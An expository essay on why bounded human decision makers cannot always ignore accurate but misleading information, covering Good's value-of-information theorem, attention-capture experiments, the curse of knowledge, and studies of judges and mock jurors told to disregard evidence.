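# Why a bounded decision maker cannot simply ignore harmful true information

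## The claim that unhelpful information can always be ignored

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better a person can expect to decide after learning it. On the standard view, this value is never below zero for a person who decides alone, because she can ignore a useless fact and choose as she would have anyway. This view assumes the free disposal of information, meaning that a decision maker can freely discard information and decide as if it had never arrived. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber (2006), in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others*, describe this assumption as typical of economic models, where it is also called "reversibility", but they doubt that it holds for real people.

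The claim that unhelpful information can always be ignored may not hold for bounded decision makers, meaning those with limited attention, memory and computation, who cannot always carry out the best policy for the information they hold. Discarding a fact is itself a task, and they may fail at it.

### The argument and Good's theorem

Suppose a person must choose one act from a fixed list. If she chooses without a signal, her policy is an act. If she first sees a signal, such as a test result or a colleague's remark, her policy is a rule that assigns an act to each possible signal. A constant rule assigns the same act to every possible signal, so it gives exactly the same result as choosing that act without a signal. Every policy she had without the signal therefore has an equivalent constant rule, so her best achievable result with the signal cannot be worse than without it.

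Martin Osborne argues in his textbook *An Introduction to Game Theory* (2003) that a person deciding alone "cannot be worse off if she has more information" because "if she wishes, she can ignore the information". Wheeler quotes this argument in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) gave expected utility theory its modern form, had already reached the same conclusion for the same reason.

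The best-known proof is in a three-page note that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson. Good considers someone who maximizes expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. When she learns a fact, she updates by conditionalization, which means she adopts the probabilities she previously held on the supposition of that fact. Good proves that she never expects to do worse by making a free observation before she chooses, and that she expects to do strictly better unless a single act is best whatever the observation shows.

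The proof turns on the order of two operations. Let f(j, k) be the probability that the observation comes out as k, multiplied by the expected utility of act j given k. Someone who chooses now must pick one act for all outcomes, so her expected utility is the largest total that a single j can reach:

max over j of [ sum over k of f(j, k) ]

Someone who waits can pick the best act separately for each outcome and then add up:

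sum over k of [ max over j of f(j, k) ]

The second quantity is at least as large as the first, because picking separately includes the possibility of picking the same act every time.

Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the gain from information with a race between two horses that seem equally likely to win. A bet on either horse wins 1 dollar or loses 2, so it is best not to bet without more information. But one horse wins three times in four in the rain, and the other wins three times in four in sunshine. After hearing an accurate weather forecast, the bettor can back the favoured horse for an expected gain of 25 cents. If the weather made no difference to the horses, she would still not bet, and the forecast would leave her no better or worse off.

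Good's theorem covers a person who gives every fact its correct weight. She never has to ignore anything, because she gives irrelevant facts no weight. The freedom to ignore information matters as a fallback for people who cannot count on weighing facts correctly. For them, the comparison of policies shows only that a signal does not worsen the best achievable result. Their actual result depends on which policy they end up following, and a signal adds bad policies to the set as well as good ones.

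### Harmful true information

Harmful true information is accurate information that lowers the expected quality of the receiver's own decision. Before the information arrives, someone with the correct probabilities would predict a worse average result with it than without it. Good never denied that an honest forecast of rain will sometimes lead a bettor to back the losing horse, but such bad luck does not make the forecast harmful in this sense.

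People have other reasons to avoid the truth. A diagnosis can make a patient miserable without making any of her choices worse. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein) reviews many situations in which people turn down free information that could have improved their decisions, sometimes because beliefs are pleasant or painful in themselves. A fact can also be dangerous in someone else's hands. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) uses that term for risks from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it, a much wider category than the one discussed here, since it includes harm to third parties. Reading also takes time. Good sets these harms and demands on time aside, and so does the discussion below.

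In a game, a player can do worse by knowing more. Wheeler takes an example from Osborne's book in which two players are unsure which of two states they are in. When both are ignorant, the second player has one safe move that is best for her, the first player makes his best reply to it, and each receives 2. Suppose the second player then learns the state, and the first player knows she has. He can predict that she will abandon the safe move for whichever risky one suits the state, so he changes his own move to protect himself, and her payoff drops to 1.5 at most. She could not fix this by ignoring what she knows, because the safe move gives her even less against his new move. His reaction to her being informed is what harms her. Osborne limits his claim to people deciding alone for this reason, so the claim should be judged on those cases.

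### When the old policy is available but out of reach

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms spells out the assumptions behind Good's proof. The observation must not change the world, as it does when a man strikes his only match to check that it is dry. The decision maker must also be certain that she will update by conditionalization and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. Skyrms imagines a prisoner whose captor is about to put a worm into his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. He also imagines a compulsive loser who updates perfectly and then picks the worst available act. Both men still have every act available that they had before the experiment. If either could commit himself to the act he would have chosen without the experiment, it would not leave him worse off.

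Neth replaces the worm with an ordinary human failing, the tendency to overreact to evidence. Ann can bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she does not know. A small bet wins or loses 1 dollar, a large bet wins 2 or loses 10, and she can also decline to bet. If she sees the first toss, she should become two-thirds confident that the second will match it. The small bet is then worth a third of a dollar and the large one minus 2 dollars. But Ann suspects that she may read too much into one toss and become so confident that she chooses the large bet. If she thinks the chance of this is above one in seven, she should expect to do better by not looking.

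Ann can still decline to bet after the toss, but by then she is overconfident and sees no reason to decline. The problem does not depend on the particular numbers in her case. Neth proves that any positive probability of failing to conditionalize produces some choice in which free information has negative value, provided that the failures do not systematically track which act is best.

Wheeler's own objection concerns a person who updates without error but whose probabilities are ranges. She puts the chance that Germany will win the next World Cup anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. She can take a bet on whether a fair coin will "match" Germany's result, where heads matches a win and tails matches a loss. She gains 1 euro if they match and loses 1 euro otherwise. Before the toss, the chance of a match is exactly one half however likely Germany is to win, so the bet is worth zero and she prefers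 it to paying 50 cents to get out. Once she learns how the coin landed, the chance of a match also ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If she judges acts by their worst case, she now values the bet at minus 80 cents and pays the 50 cents. She would pay after either heads or tails, so she would rather not see the coin. A defender of Good can answer, as some philosophers do, that this discredits worst-case reasoning or vague probabilities. That answer does not apply to Ann, who has precise probabilities and maximizes expected utility.

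In all these cases, the constant policy is still listed among the person's options. But free disposal holds only if she can carry out that policy after learning the fact, with whatever beliefs it has produced in her.

### An inspector and a weak fact

An ordinary error can turn a true fact into a loss. For example, an inspector thinks that a product is sound with probability 0.7. Approving it has a value of +1 if it is sound and −4 if it is defective, and rejecting it has a value of 0. The expected value of approval is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so she rejects it. Approval would break even at a probability of 0.8.

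The inspector may then come across a true fact in the product's favour, perhaps that an earlier batch drew no complaints. Such a fact appears with probability 0.6 if the product is sound and 0.5 if it is defective, so it is 1.2 times as probable if the product is sound. This number, called the likelihood ratio, measures how much the fact should count. Multiplying her initial odds of 7 to 3 by 1.2 gives odds of 2.8 to 1, which raises the probability that the product is sound from 0.7 to 0.74. The fact is evidence for the product, but it is too weak to change her decision.

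Suppose she treats the ratio as 3. Her odds become 7 to 1, her probability 0.875, and she approves. The probability that the product is sound and the fact appears is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the probability that it is defective and the fact appears is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the fact does not appear, she rejects and gets 0. Before anyone knows whether it will appear, her expected result is therefore 0.42 × 1 − 0.15 × 4 = −0.18. She would have done better to ignore the fact and expect 0, even though it is true and is evidence that the product is sound.

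She could not detect the harm from her own calculations. At her updated belief of 0.875, approval seems to be worth +0.375, so the fact appears to have helped her. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) shows that, in general, if we score a person's choices by her own updated beliefs, some information always looks at least as good as none. The harm appears only when we score them by the correct probabilities.

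Whitmeyer, drawing on earlier results by Morris and Shin and by Braghieri, contrasts people who overreact to information, moving too far from their initial belief, with people who underreact. For anyone who overreacts, there is some decision in which information causes an arbitrarily large loss. Someone who underreacts never does worse with a signal than without one. In the inspector's case, the value of approving rises linearly with the probability that the product is sound. If she shades every update back towards 0.7 and still arrives above 0.8, the correct probability is higher still, and approval is right. Her caution can only make her miss good products. She therefore does not have to ignore the favourable fact completely, because any reading of the ratio below about 1.71 keeps her at rejection.

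However, additional detail can still harm someone who underreacts to information. Whitmeyer describes a person whose beliefs move only half as far as they should. Like the inspector, she chooses between a safe act, which pays 0, and a risky one, which pays either 20 or −30. A coarse signal should move her probability that the risky act pays 20 from 1/2 to either 0 or 3/4. Although she underreacts, she still earns 5 on average, as much as a perfect reasoner would with that signal. A finer signal splits the good news into moderate news, which should move her to 5/8, and strong news, which should move her to 7/8. She now takes the safe act after moderate news, and her average falls to about 4.6. Whitmeyer proves that, within a broad class of updating rules, Bayes' rule is the only one under which more information never hurts and is always worth something in some decision.

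People tend to err in the inspector's direction when a signal is weak. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, gave 500 people a single signal about which of two equally likely states held, and varied the signal's strength across sixteen levels. People drew too little from signals right at least two-thirds of the time and too much from those right less than 60 percent of the time. They treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were. Prices in sports betting and stock options showed the same pattern. The inspector's fact is equivalent to a signal that is right about 55 percent of the time, which is well inside the range where people overreact.

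Her error is much larger than average, though. On the curve that Augenblick and colleagues fitted to their data, people read a ratio of 1.2 as roughly 1.27, and at that value she would still reject. An error of that size does harm only when the decision is already close. If a defect caused a loss of 2.9 instead of 4, the average error would make her approve, and her expected loss would be 0.015. A single weak fact causes a large loss only when the reader misjudges it unusually badly or it is presented unusually persuasively.

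### Four abilities in one word

Anyone who says the inspector could simply have ignored the fact assumes she had at least one of four abilities. A person may have some of these without the others.

She might avoid taking in the fact, either by not reading the sentence on her desk about the earlier batch or by skimming past it. If she can do this reliably, her probability stays at 0.7 and she never has to decide how to weigh the fact.

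To ignore the sentence once she has read it, she must decide as she would have at 0.7 while believing 0.875, which means rejecting a product she now thinks worth approving. Research on the curse of knowledge gives reason to doubt that people can do this. The curse of knowledge is the tendency of informed people to let what they know distort their predictions of what uninformed people will judge or do. *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, by Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, found that better-informed people could not ignore private information even when doing so was in their interest.

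The inspector also has to identify which facts to ignore. Ignoring all of them would avoid the loss of 0.18, but she would also forgo the gains from useful facts. Suppose that a laboratory test passes 90 percent of sound products and 20 percent of defective ones. An inspector who uses it correctly approves the product when it passes and expects to gain 0.63 − 0.06 × 4 = 0.39. The advice to ignore only unhelpful information is nearly circular, because if she knew that the weak fact's ratio was 1.2, she could use the fact correctly and would not need to ignore it, while if she thinks the ratio is 3, the fact does not look unhelpful to her.

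She may also have to choose what to process. A real file holds hundreds of pages, and if she has time for only ten, her decision depends on which ten she reads. Economists study this choice as rational inattention, using models in which the receiver weighs better decisions against the attention they require.

These abilities depend on one another. To avoid a fact, the inspector has to recognise that she should avoid it before she reads it. Sometimes she can do that by category. In Neth's example of blind grading, a teacher who knows that a student's earlier marks would sway her too much covers the names on all the papers, so she never has to work out how much any particular name should count. This works because names are easy to recognise and sit in a known place on the page. The remark about the earlier batch has no such identifying feature, and before the inspector reads it, it looks much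 like the laboratory result.

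## Attention that is not under voluntary control

The inspector could avoid being influenced by the remark about the earlier batch if she never took it in, but that would require control over what she notices. In *The Economics of Attention*, Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023) define attention as the selective allocation of a scarce mental resource to some information-processing tasks at the expense of others. They add that most of this allocation happens automatically, often without the person's awareness.

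People can still control their attention very well. In an experiment Daniel Kahneman reported in 1970, people did two tasks at once and earned money for either only if they did the main one perfectly. They protected the main task completely and gave the other whatever capacity they had left from second to second. But they had a reason to do both tasks, whereas someone who wants to ignore a fact has to give it no attention at all, and it may attract her attention anyway.

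### Bottom-up, top-down and motivational processes

Psychologists have long divided the processes that direct attention into bottom-up and top-down ones. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz add a category they call motivational.

Attention capture is a shift of attention that a stimulus causes without or against the person's intention. Bottom-up processes respond automatically to features of a stimulus, such as brightness, movement or a sudden loud noise. Contrast matters more than absolute strength, so a slow dot stands out among fast ones. Personal significance also matters. People at a noisy party often hear their own name in a conversation they were not following, so they must have been monitoring it to some extent.

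Top-down processes depend on a person's goals, beliefs and memories. They include deliberate control, as when someone strains to follow one voice among many, but they also work without a fresh decision each time. For example, a traveller on safari who has heard a warning about tigers will find orange and striped things more conspicuous. Similarly, the inspector is looking for evidence about the product's quality, and the remark about the earlier batch is such evidence, so her goal may draw her attention to the sentence she would do better to skip. Top-down processes can take up to ten times as long to act as bottom-up ones, but they hold attention for longer once they have directed it.

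Motivational processes are feelings that make it more or less attractive to attend to something. Boredom makes it unpleasant to stay with a task, while curiosity makes one subject appealing and the alternatives less so. The person still chooses where to look, but she cannot will the feeling away. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz note that curiosity can make it hard to ignore news or gossip that a person knows is unimportant. The usual argument for free disposal excludes this possibility because it rests on the assumption that people can ignore any fact they know is useless. An inspector forty pages into a table of measurements may turn with relief to an anecdote about the earlier batch, even if she expects to learn nothing from it.

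More deliberate control would not fully solve the problem, because deciding where to direct attention uses the same limited capacity as the work itself. If the inspector stopped to judge whether each sentence was worth reading, she would have less capacity for the sentences that were. Automatic processes spare her most of that effort, but they direct her attention by rough cues such as contrast and novelty, which may have little to do with how much weight a sentence should get.

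### Reading a word while trying to ignore it

In 1935, the psychologist John Ridley Stroop published the best-known demonstration of unwanted processing. In the Stroop task, people see the names of colours in coloured letters, and the two may conflict, as when the word "green" appears in red. People do markedly worse at naming the colour of the letters when the word names a different colour, though a conflicting colour causes little trouble when they read the word.

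The difficulty shows that people have processed the word's meaning, because "green" in red letters differs from "green" in green letters only in whether the meaning fits the colour. Someone who saw the word as a meaningless pattern would name both colours equally easily. The usual explanation is that a practised reader extracts a word's meaning faster than she identifies its colour, so the wrong answer is ready first and she has to suppress it.

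People cannot help reading the word, but they can usually keep it from determining their answer. They take longer to answer when the word and colour conflict, and begin to make errors only when the task exceeds a certain difficulty. The instruction to name the colour also tells them exactly which answer to reject, which is an advantage the inspector lacks.

The distracting word in the Stroop task is especially hard to ignore because it is itself a possible answer and occupies the same place as the colour. In *Failures to ignore entirely irrelevant distractors* (2008), Forster and Lavie point out that the distractors in the most common laboratory measures also usually have some connection with the task, through their location or the responses they suggest, whereas people in daily life are often distracted by things clearly unrelated to what they are doing.

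Forster and Lavie used colourful cartoon characters, such as Spiderman and Donald Duck, as irrelevant distractors. According to The Psychologist, the characters stopped interfering when the main task required a lot of perceptual work (a high perceptual load). Lavie and colleagues (2009) placed irrelevant pictures directly in people's line of sight while they searched for a letter, then gave them a surprise memory test. People recognised more of the pictures from easy searches than from hard ones, for which they did no better than chance.

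People can therefore fail to take in something directly in front of them, which is part of what free disposal requires. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz cite an experiment in which people counting passes in a basketball game failed to notice someone in a gorilla costume walking across the court, and another in which drivers talking on the phone missed traffic lights. But these lapses happened because the main task was demanding, and a demanding task can also make people miss useful information. An inspector absorbed in a difficult calculation might overlook the laboratory result as well as the remark about the earlier batch.

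### The additional singleton experiment

Researchers who study attention capture often use the additional singleton task, which Jan Theeuwes introduced in the early 1990s and discusses in *The Attentional Capture Debate* (2023). A singleton is an item that differs from all the others in a display, for example in shape or colour.

The person sees several shapes on a screen, for example one diamond among circles, and has to find the diamond and respond to a small detail inside it, such as the direction of a line. In one condition, all the shapes are the same colour. In the other, one of the circles is a different colour, for example red when everything else is green. The red circle is never the target, so she gains nothing by looking at it. The experimenter measures how much it slows her by subtracting her average response time without the red circle from her average with it. In experiments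 of this kind, the difference is usually some tens of milliseconds.

Theeuwes found that the irrelevant colour slowed people down. The search took just as long with five shapes as with seven or nine. If people had been checking the shapes one by one, more shapes would have meant a longer search, so he concluded that they were taking in the whole display at once. When he made the colour difference less conspicuous than the difference in shape, the irrelevant colour no longer captured attention. He proposed that when attention covers the whole display, it goes first to the most conspicuous item, whatever the person is looking for.

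Pinto and colleagues found a similar result in 2013. They asked people to identify a letter inside a diamond while other letters appeared inside circles. When one of the circles had a different colour, people took significantly longer to identify the letter in the diamond.

### Whether people can prevent capture

Folk and colleagues proposed a rival account at about the same time as Theeuwes's first experiments, in which a stimulus captures attention only if it matches what the person is searching for. They flashed a cue shortly before the search display appeared. A coloured cue drew attention when people were looking for a target of a particular colour, but had little effect when they were looking for a target that appeared suddenly. Cues that appeared suddenly showed the reverse pattern.

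A supporter of this view can also explain why the red circle captures attention. Someone looking for the only diamond among circles can find it by looking for whatever is unusual, a strategy psychologists call singleton detection mode. But a red circle among green shapes is unusual too. It would capture her attention because her goal was too broad. In feature search mode, by contrast, a person looks for one specific feature.

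Gaspelin and Luck (2018) tried to reconcile the two positions. Under their signal suppression hypothesis, a conspicuous item tends to attract attention, but a person can suppress it before it succeeds. Much of the support comes from an earlier experiment by Gaspelin and colleagues. In 70 percent of the trials, people searched for a target shape and tried to ignore an item in a unique colour. In the other 30 percent, letters appeared briefly inside the shapes, and people reported as many as they could. When people were looking for anything unusual, they reported more letters from the uniquely coloured item than from the other non-target items, which suggests that it had captured their attention. When they had to look for a specific shape, they reported fewer letters from it than from the others. This suggests that they had suppressed the item, because the numbers should have been about equal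 if they had been indifferent to its colour.

Theeuwes argues that these results do not undermine his original claim. The experiments that support suppression used displays with only four to six items, many different shapes, or both, so the target did not stand out. People therefore had to examine the items in small groups, focusing their attention on a narrow area that he calls the attentional window. A conspicuous item outside the window does not capture attention, so no special mechanism is needed to suppress it.

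Wang and Theeuwes tested this by repeating the letter experiment with displays of different sizes. With four items, they found the same apparent suppression as Gaspelin and colleagues. With ten, people reported more letters from the uniquely coloured item than from the others, which is evidence of capture.

Stilwell and Gaspelin seemed to find the opposite. They asked participants to find a diamond among many differently shaped items, sometimes including a very conspicuous distractor in a unique colour. Participants were slightly faster when the distractor was present (926 milliseconds on average) than when it was absent (936). Theeuwes accepts that participants ignored the distractor, but he explains the gain by the order in which they searched. They knew that the target was green, so a red item left them one fewer place to check.

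The attentional window would be a weak explanation if a narrow window could be inferred only from the absence of capture, but Belopolsky and colleagues tested it independently. They reused displays from an older experiment by Jonides and Yantis, in which people searched for a letter among three, five or seven letters, one red and the rest green. The red letter was no more likely than any other to be the target, and people in that experiment did not start with it. Belopolsky and colleagues had some people spread their attention across the displays and others focus on one location. The red letter captured attention only in the people who spread it.

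This is good evidence that the breadth of attention matters, but top-down control is still part of the explanation. If, as Theeuwes says, people searched only the green items because they knew the target was never red, then they were using knowledge to keep their attention off a distractor. He and Gaspelin and Luck disagree partly about whether to call that suppression, and partly about whether it works when the target stands out. The result with ten items supports Theeuwes on the second question. But no one in the debate claims that a conspicuous item always captures attention, and the experiments give little support to the idea that people can keep their attention off it merely by intending to.

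### From coloured shapes to facts in an argument

People who avoid capture in these experiments usually know something simple about the distractor or the target. Gaspelin and Luck now hypothesise that people suppress specific features, such as a particular colour, and cannot suppress conspicuousness in general, so they have to know which colour to avoid. In a laboratory task they can learn this because the target is green and the distractor red on trial after trial. People do not always need long practice to use such knowledge. Theeuwes describes an experiment by Kaptein and colleagues in which people could search one colour and ignore another even when the relevant colour changed from trial to trial, as long as a cue indicated which colour was relevant.

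A reader may learn to skip a column that always contains advertisements, because its position identifies it. A varied stream of messages may have no such regularity, and the inspector has no similar cue for the remark about the earlier batch. Whoever prepares the file can also make the remark larger or place it first. On a screen, the remark could appear suddenly, and in Jonides and Yantis's task, suddenly appearing items captured attention whatever people were searching for.

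Experience can also make a distractor harder to ignore. The Psychonomic Society's *Useful in the past, distracting in the future* explains that objects which once brought a reward capture attention more easily even after the reward has stopped. In its example, a researcher notices a routine email from a journal because an earlier one brought news of an accepted paper. If the inspector has found remarks about earlier batches useful, she may notice this one more readily, even though it is too weak to change her decision.

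The singleton experiments support few conclusions about arguments. Someone whose attention goes to the red circle finds the diamond a fraction of a second late, but she does not form a false belief or make a worse decision about anything that matters to her. The delay is also too short for her to read a sentence, let alone follow an argument. These experiments can help explain why a reader's eyes land on one sentence before another, and the Stroop task shows that she will probably register the meaning of a familiar word once they do. Neither kind of experiment tests whether she understands, believes or gives weight to a whole statement she had meant to skip.

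She also has seconds or minutes in which to stop reading, and deliberate control works much better over that span. Research on investors suggests that people use this control. Investors log in to their accounts less often after the market has fallen, and Loewenstein and Wojtowicz cite a finding by Sicherman and colleagues that this holds even at weekends, when the market is closed and they would learn nothing new. These investors seem to avoid attending to their losses by leaving the account closed, which is much easier than opening it and disregarding the figures.

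### Irrelevant information in a choice

An economic experiment comes closer to the inspector's situation, because it measured the quality of decisions. *The relevance of irrelevant information* (Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay, 2020) studied two kinds of clutter in choice problems. One was unavailable options, which people could see but not choose. The other was information about the options that had no bearing on which was best. The 222 participants each answered more than 40 questions, according to *Irrelevant Information Interferes With Making Decisions, New Research Reveals* (Gallagher, 2020).

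In such a problem, neither kind of clutter changes the best available choice. A person with free disposal would ignore the clutter. She would make the same choice as she would without it, take no more time, and pay nothing to have it removed. The experiment tested all three predictions.

People chose worse when the problems contained clutter, but how much each kind contributes is less clear. In the published article, Chadd and colleagues report that unavailable options and irrelevant information lead to worse decisions, and that each strengthens the other's effect. An earlier version, a chapter of Chadd's *Essays in Behavioral Economics* (2019), attributes the worse decisions to the combination of the two. The combined effect is therefore the safer finding to rely on, and a single irrelevant column in a table may not noticeably raise the rate of mistakes.

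The combined effect may arise partly because unavailable options and irrelevant features multiply the number of entries. Suppose a table lists five available options and three relevant features of each, which makes 15 entries. Adding five unavailable options doubles the number to 30, and so does adding three irrelevant features. Adding both produces 60 entries, of which only the original 15 matter. The reader then has to filter out unavailable options and irrelevant features at the same time, and a mistake with either can put a worthless entry into her comparison.

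Both kinds of irrelevant material slowed decisions, though they do not seem to have harmed decision quality equally. Slower decisions alone do not make the material harmful true information, because that term covers only losses in decision quality. Material that caused mistakes does qualify if it was accurate and people would have chosen better without it.

People were also willing to pay for less clutter. Chadd and colleagues found that this "preference for simplicity" went beyond the wish to choose well or to save time. People apparently disliked sorting through the material even when it did not make their choices worse or slower. The payments are therefore strong evidence that discarding information is a burden, but they would overstate the damage to decisions if used to measure it.

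The inspector overrated a weak fact, but the clutter in this experiment harmed decisions in a different way. An irrelevant product feature can lead to a mistake without persuading the reader of anything, because she has to find the relevant features among the others and may miss one or lose track of a comparison. Even a person who perfectly weighed every fact she attended to could still choose badly.

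Gallagher reports that Chadd advises letting consumers decide what is irrelevant to them and giving them the option to hide it. A shopper who can hide sold-out products no longer has to filter them out by eye. The payments for simplicity suggest that many people would use such an option, at least when they can see that a display is cluttered. They have less reason to use it when they do not notice the influence of irrelevant information. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz observe that perceptual processes edit what people sense before it reaches awareness, so people tend to overlook the resulting biases and do nothing to counter them.

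## Setting aside a fact one already knows

Once the inspector has read the remark about the earlier batch, she can ignore it only by deciding as she would have without it. Psychologists would call the remark to-be-ignored information, meaning information that a person has already received but has been told to disregard, or would earn money by disregarding. In experiments with forecasting tasks, quizzes and mock trials, such information usually affects people's answers. Many psychologists have concluded that people cannot disregard what they know, though a more recent view is that they often can but do not want to.

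### Predicting the forecasts of people who know less

Camerer and colleagues based their 1989 experiment on a rule of probability called the law of iterated expectations. Suppose one person has read a report on a company, and another has read the same report and also knows what the company went on to earn. If the second person wants to predict the first one's forecast, her best prediction is whatever the report alone supports, and the actual earnings should make no difference. Camerer and colleagues modelled the prediction people really make as a mixture:

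prediction = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (forecast from the report alone)

Someone who ignores the earnings completely has a w of 0. Someone who assumes that everybody knows them has a w of 1.

In the first stage of the experiment, 51 business students read reports on eight real companies and forecast each company's earnings for 1980. Two months later, two groups of nine students received the same reports with the true earnings added. They traded an asset that paid a dividend equal to the first group's average forecast, so the true earnings had no effect on what the asset paid. Prices still settled between the average forecast and the true earnings. The data ruled out both w = 0 and w = 1, where w is the weight traders gave to the true earnings.

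One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how the mistake can arise. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had reduced the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. That sentence stands out to a reader who knows the 1980 figure only because it explains a rise she already knows about, so she may think that anyone would have added the 30 cents back.

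Another 32 students made the same predictions individually, without trading. They earned a dollar for each prediction within 10 percent of the true average forecast, and 13 of them learned that average after every guess. Their predictions still leaned towards the actual earnings, and the 13 who received feedback did no better than the rest. Students who did the task without knowing the earnings showed no such lean. These individual predictions are a fair test of Osborne's claim about people who decide alone. Although they concern other people, the first group had already given its forecasts and could not react to what anyone knew.

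The traders' final estimates showed about half as much bias as the individual predictions. Camerer and colleagues attribute this to the less biased traders, who seemed to know this about themselves and traded somewhat more often, giving the others a chance to learn from them. The halving is a rough figure, since the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The result is also little help to someone like the inspector, who has no market where others' trades could correct her estimate.

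### Paying for the harmful answer

People who knew that a fact would mislead them could try to avoid learning it. Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether they do by showing 66 students three short video clips, each of which flickered between two almost identical pictures. In one pair, the shadow of a helicopter was missing from the second picture. Such differences are hard to spot but obvious once pointed out. The students guessed what percentage of their classmates would find the difference unaided, earning $10 for a guess within 2 percentage points and $5 for one within 5.

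Students who had not been given the answer guessed 30 percent on average, and those who had been given it guessed 58 percent. The true figure was 20 percent. The informed guesses earned an average of 45 cents, and the uninformed ones earned $1.21. The answer was accurate and free, but it made students worse at a task they were paid to do well, so it fits the definition of harmful true information.

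For one of the clips, each student could give up a 50-cent bonus to open an envelope containing the answer. Nineteen of the 66, or 29 percent, opened it. They guessed 55 percent on average and none of them earned anything, while those who left it closed guessed 35 percent and earned $1.49. The price may have led some students to think the answer was worth having, but in another of the experiments the choice was free. People were paid according to someone else's predictions of how long others would need to solve a puzzle, and they could choose a predictor who knew the solution or one who did not. Of 53 people, 33 chose the informed predictor, and the informed predictors earned less.

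Experience helped. In a third experiment, 59 students chose six times between the earnings of an informed guesser and those of an uninformed one, with a 10-cent fee for the informed guesser. From the third round on, they also learned after each choice what percentage of people had actually spotted the difference. The share who chose the informed guesser fell from 34 percent in the fourth round to 19 percent in the sixth.

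This result is consistent with the failure of feedback in the earlier study, because the two tasks ask people to learn different things. The 13 students who received feedback in 1989 had to learn to discount a fact they knew, while the students in 2006 only had to learn which stack of guesses paid better. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an early auction with a similar result, though it had just 18 participants. At first, most bidders offered money for the companies' true earnings, but after four rounds very few did, and some wanted to be paid to receive them. People may find it easier to learn that a kind of fact hurts them than to learn how to prevent the harm.

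Loewenstein and colleagues warn against applying their results too widely. Their tasks all involved an insight that looks obvious afterwards. With trivia questions, knowing the answer often improves people's predictions, because they can infer from a surprising answer that few others will get it right. The experiments also do not show how much knowledge harms decisions that don't involve predicting other people. The inspector's decision is one of these, and the closest evidence on it comes from the courts.

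### Judges who have heard what they must disregard

Courts often exclude true and relevant information. A judge who decides a case without a jury may have to rule evidence inadmissible and then reach a verdict as if she had never heard it. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) tested whether judges can do this by giving 265 sitting American judges written cases to decide. For each case, some judges read a version without the inadmissible information and others read a version with it. The table compares the first group with judges who had the information but were obliged to disregard it, in most cases because they had just excluded it themselves.

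| Information to disregard | Decision | Judges who never had it | Judges who had to disregard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's settlement demand of $175,000 | Average damages | $1,396,000 | $612,000 |
| Plaintiff's settlement demand of $10 million | Average damages | $808,000 | $2,210,000 |
| Plaintiff's private talk with his lawyer | Ruled for the plaintiff | 55.6% | 29.2% |
| Sexual history of the complainant in an assault case | Convicted | 49.1% | 20.0% |
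| Plaintiff's old convictions for fraud | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
| What a defendant revealed under a promise that it would not count against him | Average sentence | 78 months | 85.9 months |
| Drugs and a murder weapon found in a search | Found the search justified | 23.9% | 27.7% |
| Confession after police refused the suspect a lawyer | Convicted | 17.7% | 20.7% |

The information affected decisions in the first six rows, though the result for the old fraud convictions was only marginally significant. In the case about the private conversation, the plaintiff had admitted to his lawyer that he never asked for the film credit he was suing over. Judges ruled that the law protected this conversation, but then mostly ruled against him. Several wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from such a case, an option it did not offer. Those judges apparently doubted that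 they could set the conversation aside.

In the last two rows, the judges seem to have set the written confession aside. It included details that only the robber could have known, yet it barely changed the conviction rate. With groups this large, the experiment would very probably have detected a difference of 30 percentage points, but it could easily have missed one of 10. It is therefore good evidence that the judges resisted most of the confession's influence, and weaker evidence that they resisted all of it.

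Wistrich and colleagues are unsure why these two cases differed. They doubt that judges take constitutional rights more seriously, since it is hard to see why judges would care less about a client's privilege. They suggest that the judges may have expected closer review on appeal, or may have rules of thumb for familiar situations, such as a police officer who claims to have smelled drugs. A judge who always rejects such a claim does not have to reconstruct how likely the search had seemed to succeed before its result was known. Her decision is the same whatever the search turns up, so her rule is close to the constant rule in the argument for free disposal. The inspector could protect herself similarly with a fixed rule for remarks about earlier batches.

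### Juries and instructions to disregard

Many more experiments have used mock jurors, who read or hear a staged case and give a verdict. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 48 such studies, with 8,474 participants, in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it favoured, and that a judge's instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. They describe the remaining effect as small but "quite robust" (quoted in Stetson University's *Pay No Attention to the Man Behind the Curtain*). When the evidence favoured the prosecution, instructions worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally.

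Individual studies vary widely. Wistrich and colleagues describe an early one from the University of Chicago, in which thirty mock juries heard a case about a car accident. Awards averaged $33,000 when juries learned the driver had no insurance and $37,000 when they learned he was insured. When the judge told jurors to disregard the insurance, the average rose to $46,000. In later studies, the effect of instructions to disregard evidence has ranged from backfiring like this to complete success, and in some the jurors overcompensated, giving more lenient verdicts than if they had never heard the evidence. Overcompensation is also a failure of free disposal, since a juror who could discard the evidence would give the same verdict she would have given without it.

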